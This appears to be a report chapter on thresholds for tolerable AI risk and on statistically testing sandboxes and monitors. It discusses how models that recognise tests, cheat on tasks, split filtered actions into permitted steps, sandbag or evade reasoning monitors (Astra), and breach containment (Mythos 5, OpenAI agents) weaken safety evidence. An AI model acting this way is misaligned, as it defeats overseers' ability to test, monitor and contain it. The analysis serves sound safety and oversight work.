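A developer that could measure its risk perfectly would still have to decide how much risk is too much. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, to distinguish risk tolerance from a risk threshold. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society or a person will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. Scientists can help estimate the risk, but tolerance depends on public attitudes and values. The paper criticizes AI safety frameworks for leaving the question "How safe is safe enough?" unanswered.

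How much risk is acceptable depends partly on who would bear it. Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. The British bands likewise allow workers ten times the risk they allow the public. An AI developer's employees chose to work there and share in its profits, but an escaped model could attack a company whose owner did neither and may live in a country where the developer pays no tax. A limit that the developer's staff would accept for themselves is therefore likely to be too loose for everyone else.

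A numerical threshold would also have to account for benefits, but only those gained by restarting now rather than after more work on the safeguards. A paused model might speed up medical research, so each week of delay could mean lost lives as well as lost revenue. If another two weeks of work would halve the risk, the developer has to show what the world would lose in those two weeks, which is usually much less than the total value of the model.

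Many developers avoid the question of an absolute limit by considering marginal risk, the amount by which their model increases the risk over some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that companies choose inconsistent baselines. The baseline can also move. If each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to the risk from the models before it, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the total grows to 2.6 times the original. An escape during training has no obvious baseline, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about loss-of-control scenarios in general. Unlike criminal attacks on companies, such escapes did not happen before AI existed.

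The period a threshold covers matters because small risks accumulate. Suppose regulators allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach per run. A developer with 50 runs a year would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one breach, and ten such developers together would have a 39 per cent chance. To keep the combined risk at 1 in 1,000 per year, each of the 500 runs would have to stay below about 1 in 500,000. A per-run limit is easier to apply to a particular restart, but somebody has to derive it from an annual limit for the whole industry and tighten it as the number of runs grows. Without that adjustment, a developer could meet the limit by splitting one long run into ten short ones.

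Bridge designers do a similar conversion. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects safety limits from many fields, gives an American target that works out at about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a bridge's 75-year life, or about 1 in 320,000 per year. Murray and colleagues convert aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour to one event in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that never landed would have one event about every 11 years for each type of failure that only just met the limit.

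### Published proposals for tolerable AI risk

Few people have proposed a number. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has suggested that the acceptable chance of human extinction from AI should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He reasons that if we accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, we should accept a much smaller chance of extinction. Most people would agree with the comparison, but his starting figure is debatable because it is a thousand times stricter than the benchmark for core damage that the American nuclear regulator endorsed in 1990.

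Russell concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. His article quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, ranging from 10 per cent (Sundar Pichai of Google) to 25 per cent (Dario Amodei of Anthropic). The quoted estimates have no time period. Spreading 10 per cent evenly over a century gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, which produces Russell's multiples. If the danger falls mostly in the next ten years, the multiples are ten times larger.

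Russell's limit, a 1 in a billion annual chance of extinction, can also be compared with the one in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which rules out a 1 in 10 million annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For an event that kills exactly 1,000, that limit corresponds to 0.0001 expected deaths per year. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so Russell's limit corresponds to eight expected deaths per year, 80,000 times as many. To be equally strict about expected deaths, Russell would have to demand odds of about 1 in 80 trillion. The difference doesn't make either figure wrong, but it shows that both were chosen because they sound reasonable, without a shared principle behind them. A small probability can seem strict and still permit a great deal of expected harm, particularly if future generations count among the losses.

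The LessWrong post argues more generally that people should tolerate a much lower risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing. One of its examples is the Citicorp Center in New York, where a 1 in 16 annual chance of collapse was unacceptable. Its author thinks abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates. That is sensible advice for a developer deciding whether to stay paused, but it provides no way to tell when the pause has lasted long enough.

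Other proposals give the wording of a threshold but leave the numbers blank. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes such thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. The rule limits only the increase in risk, so it also has the problem of the moving baseline.

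Companies have mostly declined to give numbers for the risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance and notes that it has no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment. The company had said that the science of AI risk assessment was still developing. The assessment replies that the company will operate with some tolerance anyway, so it should state the one it currently uses. This seems right for restarts in particular, because a developer that resumes a paused run accepts the remaining risk whether or not it has estimated it.

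### Attempts to model AI risk in numbers

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made the most detailed attempt so far to put figures into a chain like the one above. Its work concerns AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and states, but the structure is similar. In that work, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

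The first step is to choose which scenarios to model, because attackers, targets and methods can be combined in 560 ways in one example. The second is to estimate each factor as it would be without AI, using past incidents and published statistics. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given level of capability, usually measured by its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible annual losses rather than one figure. This is meant to support claims such as "a model that scores above this level has a 90 per cent chance of causing over $1 billion in expected annual damage", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

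SaferAI tried the crucial step of converting a benchmark score into a probability in a small pilot. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used five of the 40 hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had solved these five in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each exercise, experts assumed that it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model could create and deploy working malware.

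The experts started from a 25 per cent chance without AI. They estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. These ranges are fairly narrow, but they cover only one step of one attack. Only seven experts answered every question, and they had 15 minutes for each exercise. The researchers discarded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood the questions, and the remaining experts still disagreed widely.

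The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Nine human experts worked on only one of these, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary security experts for all nine kinds of attack.

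In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the expected damage fell because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large decrease. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall occurred because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the extreme losses and lowered the average.

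The risk estimates are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of how much AI multiplies the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, with an average difference of less than 6 per cent. They disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated experts sometimes gave values 70 per cent lower. This is a problem for a threshold based on expected harm, because severity is a quantity and, unlike a probability, has no upper limit.

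In the human experts' results, the average loss was also higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A few extreme cases therefore determined most of the average, and the experts know least about those cases. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which is a good reason to do the calculation even if nobody should rely on the total yet.

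In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method that nuclear engineers use. They search systematically for hazards instead of picking familiar scenarios, trace how each could lead to harm, and then place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. They say that AI is harder to assess than a reactor partly because AI systems adapt to new contexts and nobody can fully inspect how they work. Bands reflect this uncertainty better than precise figures would, but they may be too coarse for deciding whether to restart. A repair that cut the risk by two-thirds would be well worth making, yet it could leave the run in the same band.

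Estimates of biological risk also mix measured and estimated inputs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Luca Righetti that uses historical studies, expert opinion and forecasting to turn test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk. In one case, researchers asked how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. A trial with volunteers could measure the 10 per cent, but the number of students who would want to start an epidemic would have to be estimated from other evidence.

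None of these models has passed the test insurers apply to flood risk models, which is a check against records of actual floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes these models are meant to predict have not occurred, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose. They also warn that many estimates are effectively lower bounds, because analysts include only the scenarios they have thought of. The Davis-Besse calculation went wrong in this way when it left out corrosion. A limit on tolerable risk needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low.

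A developer can allow for some of this by modelling how failures are connected. Jackson and colleagues describe one proposal based on a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Such a network could include the possibility that one flaw disables both the sandbox and the alarm, but it needs far more data. An event with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 probabilities, and one with ten requires 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess.

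Models that give different estimates of a risk may still show that the same measures would reduce it. Jackson and colleagues describe a case in which two models give very different estimates of annual damage but rank the same safeguards in the same order. A developer with a paused run could use such models to choose between a faster shutdown and another layer of containment, even if their estimates of the remaining risk ranged from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300. But if the limit were 1 in 1,000, the developer could not use them to decide whether to restart.

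## Can testing show that a threshold has been met?

Testing can show that a safeguard fails less than about once in a hundred attempts or, with a lot of effort, less than once in ten thousand, if the tests resemble real use and the model stays the same. A long training run may need a far lower failure rate, which a developer can hardly establish by counting trials without a failure. With better statistical methods, the same evidence can support a failure rate ten or a hundred times lower, but only for the kinds of failure somebody thought to look for.

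### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer stages 300 escape attempts and the sandbox holds every time. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be just low enough for 300 attempts to miss. To see how high it could be, assume that each attempt gets out with the same probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance of n clean results in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20:

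(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very nearly e^(−np), so np must equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the rule suits samples of more than 30. In the table, the sample is a training run of a million episodes.

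| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures to expect in a million episodes at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

A record of 30,000 clean trials is compatible with 100 failures in the run's one million episodes. To bring that down to one failure, the developer needs three million clean trials, three times the number of episodes. The trials can run in parallel, so if each takes an hour, 10,000 copies of the model can finish them in under two weeks. But if a trial uses as much computing as an episode, the test uses three times as much computing as the run.

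One failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The invented monitor missed one of 500 attempts, so the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.95 per cent, just under the 1 per cent allowed.

The 95 per cent confidence also applies only to a single series of trials planned in advance. A developer that wants to restart will repair the sandbox after a failed series and try again. Suppose the repairs achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1 per cent. Each new series of 300 trials then has about a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures, and after 14 series there is about an even chance that at least one has produced none. A resumption standard should therefore require the developer to report every series, including those it abandoned.

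### The limits that software engineers found

Engineers ran into this problem when aircraft and nuclear plants began to depend on software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for some time without failing and calculated how long anyone could expect it to continue. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ clean ones is:

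t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the period ahead is as long as the period already observed without an escape, the chance that it will also pass without one is one half. A month without an escape would therefore give an even chance of another month without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without an escape, the observer would first need to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing one.

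Most observers do know something else, such as how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini included this knowledge as a prior belief, which the test results then strengthen or weaken. In one example, the goal was a 50 per cent chance that a program would run for a million hours without failing, and the test had lasted only 1,000 hours. With a typical choice of prior, the observer could reach 50 per cent only by starting at 46 per cent. The test added four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

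A strong prior needs its own evidence. If a company's methods have succeeded in all n of its projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good the methods were, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe restarts, that would be 90 per cent. Even this is generous, because the ninth model may not be like the other eight.

Good design can justify more confidence. The paper recommends small changes to trusted designs, simplicity, and keeping critical safety functions in separate parts. A developer can build a sandbox or a shutdown control this way, but can hardly build a new frontier model this way.

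Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year. Their example was a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate of the rate.

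Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, two versions should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would keep believing an estimate that was 1,000 times too optimistic. In a well-known experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. A developer that tests its sandbox and its monitor separately and multiplies their failure rates is also assuming that the failures are unrelated.

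Regulators responded in different ways. According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour did not cover software faults. The guidance for certifying aircraft software set no figure for errors because nobody could estimate them with enough confidence, and relied on good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a compromise in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

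Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that only shifted the doubt to whether the simulations were realistic and their results correctly judged. They also rejected the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that there is a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. How much a test can prove depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

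### Where AI tests break the formula

The 3/n rule requires the trials to be a fair sample of what the model will do during the run. OpenAI concedes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. A developer who runs a thousand one-hour tests, for example, learns little about the fortieth hour of a session, especially if the model has lost track of its instructions by then.

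Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer that runs 300 trials with one wording has therefore measured the risk only for that wording.

The trials must also be independent, but AI tests often repeat the same scenarios. Suppose 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios with 100 attempts at each. If the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has something closer to 300 trials, and the limit is nearer 1 per cent than 1 in 10,000. In an extreme case, all 30,000 trials take place in one correctly configured sandbox, and the developer learns almost nothing about how often its staff get the settings wrong. The escape of September 2026 began with a configuration error.

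Finally, the formula assumes a constant failure rate, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so a clean record for one checkpoint may not hold for a later one. The developer could test checkpoints throughout the run, but spreading 30,000 trials over 100 checkpoints leaves 300 for each, which raises the upper limit on each checkpoint's failure rate to 1 per cent. Repairs raise a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that engineers seem able to rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

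### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell tests from real work may behave better in the tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research found signs of this in September 2025. In their experiments, extra training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but afterwards the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts how the researchers tested whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. They inserted or removed passages of reasoning that recognised the test, and covert actions were rarer when those passages were present. Part of the improvement from 13 to 0.4 per cent may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, but nobody knows how much.

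Other companies have reported the same trend. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. It also warns that such mentions give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1 per cent of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

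Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly to judge which of 746 records of AI sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

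These scores depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the 2025 study with 0.83, scored 0.76 on the new set. Li and colleagues found that questions that reveal recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another, and that a fixed set of questions can understate a model's score by up to 0.08. If a developer blocked any run whose model scored above 0.8, the choice of questions could determine whether the run went ahead.

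The scores measure what a model can recognise, which may differ from what it does with that knowledge. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on this awareness is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' internal awareness of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions. In another study, by Knecht and colleagues, adding or removing mentions of a test had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. Li and colleagues suggest that a model might even behave worse in a test it recognises, because actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

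Developers have no standard way to correct test results for a model's ability to recognise tests. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, 30,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 3,000 unrecognised ones. If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, all 30,000 count.

### When the scoring rule decides

People can agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about the result. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The horizon is longer when cheated tasks count as successes rather than failures.

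Suppose a policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below that threshold under one scoring rule and well above it under the others. More trials would not resolve this, because the scoring rules differ on what counts as success. Counting cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure, makes sense for measuring useful work. But a model that gets around the rules of a task may also get around a sandbox, so that figure could be the most misleading one for deciding on safeguards.

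Containment tests also require someone to decide what counts as a failure. A model might get through the inner wall of a sandbox and stop at the outer one, or a monitor with a ten-minute limit might raise the alarm after eleven. OpenAI made such a judgement in its summer replay, when it rated the actions its safeguards missed as low-severity. A developer can write rules for the cases it foresees. For the rest, it could ask for a ruling from someone who doesn't know whether that ruling will let the run restart.

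### Forecasting rare behaviour

Counting only failures loses information, because a test records a refusal of a dangerous request as a success even if the model might have answered when asked again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour for each query, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries.

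If p is the probability that a query produces the behaviour, −log(−log p) for the riskiest queries rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries (1 time in 460) and about 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000 (1 time in 60). A developer could therefore anticipate this risk at 100,000 queries even if it had never seen a harmful answer.

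When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests that included smaller samples, the figure was 72 per cent for the riskiest query, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. This is an advance on the 3/n rule, but a developer would still need a forecast well below its limit, because tenfold errors are common enough to plan for.

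Angell and colleagues found a way to measure the small probabilities themselves with less computation. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they took 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Most developers could not practically repeat every test 10,000 times.

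They therefore altered a model's internal activity to make a deliberately unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's rate of harmful answers is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. With the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30,000 trials without a harmful answer just to show that the rate was no higher.

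Both methods need a reliable way to recognise the bad behaviour, so neither would detect a kind of escape that nobody had defined. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers do not adapt. The weighting method would probably be hard to use on a training episode with thousands of steps, because small differences between the safe and unsafe versions compound with each step. Neither method tests whether the sandbox is configured correctly.

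### Real incidents and modest claims

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on past incidents. OpenAI did this after its long-horizon model misbehaved, and it reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This link between test results and actual use is valuable because running more simulated trials cannot establish it, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. Tests based on past incidents also favour failures that resemble those incidents.

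Supervised use provides the most realistic trials. If 3,000 closely watched sessions pass without a serious incident, a developer can put the rate in such sessions below about 1 in 1,000 without relying on the accuracy of a simulation. However, any failure in these trials is real, so they are suitable only when the developer has already limited the damage a failure could do.

The developer can also rely less on each safeguard. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate also had to have a separate protection system. Similarly, a developer might assume that its monitor has a miss rate of at least 1 per cent, however good the test results, and compensate by keeping passwords out of reach or approving fewer episodes at a time. If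 its tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 episodes, the expected number of failures in 1,000 approved episodes is at most 0.1.

Results are also easier to judge when the developer reports an upper limit instead of a single value. Readers may take "no escapes in 300 attempts" to mean that the escape rate is zero, when the result shows only that the rate is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the threshold applies to the upper limit, a developer that has run too few trials will fail and must run more to pass.

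This covers only the uncertainty that comes from the number of trials. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini wanted engineers to include their doubts about their assumptions too. If a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its simulation is misleading, it can hardly be more than 90 per cent confident in the result, even after a billion trials.

### When a red team finds nothing

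A red team's attacks are not a random sample, so the 3/n rule cannot turn its failed attempts into a failure rate. Three hundred variations on one idea may count as only one trial. But skilled attackers learn from each attempt and look for weak points, so in a day they may find a hole that an ordinary training run would hit once in a million episodes. If they find nothing, the developer has learned that those particular people or agents failed to get out with the access and time they had.

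*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests two questions for drug trials that report no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. For a red team, the second question is how many hours it searched, and the formula from 1993 gives a rough idea of how much those hours show. If a team has searched for 200 hours without success and nobody knows anything else about the sandbox, the chance of finding nothing in another 2,000 hours is 200/2,200, or about 9 per cent. A training run with 1,000 agents reaches 2,000 agent-hours in two hours. The comparison is crude, since most of those agents will not be trying to escape and a red team may run out of ideas long before it runs out of time. But it suggests that a red team should search for many more hours than the model could spend trying to escape.

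A developer can check how thorough a testing team is by secretly planting ten flaws in a copy of the sandbox. The team's failure to find any other flaws is some evidence that none exist if it finds nine of the planted ones, but very little if it finds only three. Even a high score could overstate the team's thoroughness if planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones.

Most red teams find something at first, and engineers repair it. Littlewood and Strigini found that in ordinary software, each further improvement then takes proportionally more testing. In one control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, but this took nearly 12 times as much testing in total. The most serious faults tend to show up early, while the remaining ones are individually rare and may be numerous. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each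 have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

In the invented case, the red team found five holes in two weeks, the last of them yesterday. At that rate, it will find another in about three days, unless the repairs have made the remaining holes much harder to find. The team could test whether they have by attacking for another few weeks, which is longer than the developer has been paused so far.

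## Why can safeguards that work today fail against later models?

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on how capable the model is. If a sandbox has held one model through 30,000 escape attempts, the developer knows that a model with that much skill and persistence rarely gets out. The developer knows much less about whether the sandbox will hold the next model, which may try things the first one never would have.

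Software sandboxes, monitors and alignment training work only if they are good enough for the particular model, so they can fail against a more capable one. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that as models become more capable, the safeguards that contain and monitor them "must evolve as well". Some safeguards barely depend on the model's ability. Disconnecting a machine from the network cuts off any model running on it, and no model can steal a password that isn't stored within its reach. But developers need connections to run and watch their experiments, so they can't rely on isolation alone.

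### What changes when the model gets stronger

An unchanged sandbox can become less secure as models get better at finding weaknesses. When OpenAI's agents attacked its research environments in the autumn, they found a flaw in a widely used data-compression tool. According to The Straits Times, the tool's maintainers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security hole, but had not released a new version. The hole had therefore been open for months, and the environments would have passed any test by an attacker too weak to find it.

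A later model can get past a safeguard because it is more persistent than earlier models, even if it is no more skilled. The long-horizon model that OpenAI described in July kept trying for an hour to get around a restriction, where earlier models gave up. If two equally skilled models each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a weakness in any given minute, one that gives up after five minutes will escape in about 5 per cent of sessions, and one that keeps going for an hour will escape in about 45 per cent. Both would get the same score on a five-minute test. OpenAI describes only one such task in detail and gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to persistence. The earlier models may have given up partly because they lacked the skill to see anything worth trying.

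A model that works for longer can also split a forbidden action into many permitted steps. In another of OpenAI's examples, a filter blocked an action the long-horizon model attempted, so the model divided it into steps that the filter let through. A monitor that rates each step separately may miss the forbidden action even if it rates every step correctly. Longer plans give a monitor more chances to notice something, and this model openly wrote that it was working around the filter. But a monitor can use those chances only if it follows the whole session, so OpenAI added one that does.

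A stronger model may also reveal less to monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what appears there. Forkast reports scores for this kind of control of 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested.

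OpenAI points out that it mostly saw this when it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no hidden messages in the reasoning. The results are therefore evidence of what Astra can do, but not much evidence of what it tends to do. That is only partly reassuring for anyone setting a detection threshold, because the monitor is mainly needed when a model does try to evade it.

Astra passes its work through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking this looped design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that within a year, monitoring models by reading their reasoning will very probably no longer do the job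 OpenAI relies on it for.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, interviewed 25 experts about such problems. They disagreed about whether designs that reason internally will replace current ones. But AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. It warns that developers could lose some oversight without noticing, because they don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on. *Loss of oversight*, a post about the same research, calls the general rise in models' capabilities the dominant problem.

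Even readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cyber evaluations that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic later ran its newer monitors on the records, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Those that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also treated the model's claim as true. Newer models also tend to be better at recognising tests, so a test that finds no problems may be weaker evidence of safety for a newer model than for an older one.

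Developers also run more copies of their models. Ten times as many copies make ten times as many attempts to escape the same sandbox, and one copy's discovery can help the rest. Ideas already pass between AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read the result that OpenAI's model had posted without permission, then produced one of the record-setting entries that built on it. A developer that tests only one agent may also overestimate how well a team will behave. In research summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

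Behaviour that nobody has thought to test is the hardest to prepare for. OpenAI's evaluations had missed the long-horizon model's failures, and Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

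### From one breach to fifty

These changes affect different links in the chain from episode to harm, so their effects multiply. In the invented run of a million episodes, the developer expected one uncontrolled breach. Now suppose it keeps the same safeguards for a stronger model that makes unsafe attempts just as rarely. This model defeats containment in 1 attempt per 10, up from 1 in 100, and staff fail to stop 1 breach in 2, up from 1 in 10:

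1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 50

If containment fails ten times as often with the stronger model and stopping fails five times as often, the developer should expect 50 uncontrolled breaches, rather than the one it would expect if it relied on its test results from the weaker model. These figures are illustrative.

Better alignment could make up for this, but to get back to one breach, the new model would have to make an unsafe attempt in only 1 episode per 50,000. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Halving the attempts would still leave 25 breaches. A reduction as large as the one OpenAI measured in o3's covert actions would leave about 1.5, provided that none of the measured reduction came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

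### How long a safety margin lasts

A safety margin lasts only until models catch up with it. If the relevant ability doubles every T months, a margin of factor M lasts for

T × log₂(M) months

because log₂(M) is the number of doublings that use it up. As an illustration, a fourfold margin with a four-month doubling time lasts eight months. The margin and the ability have to be in the same units. If a sandbox would take a human expert 40 hours to break, for example, it has a fourfold margin over a model that can manage ten-hour tasks.

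AISI has measured how fast models are improving at hacking. It gives them tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed substantially better than both trends predicted. AISI does not know whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

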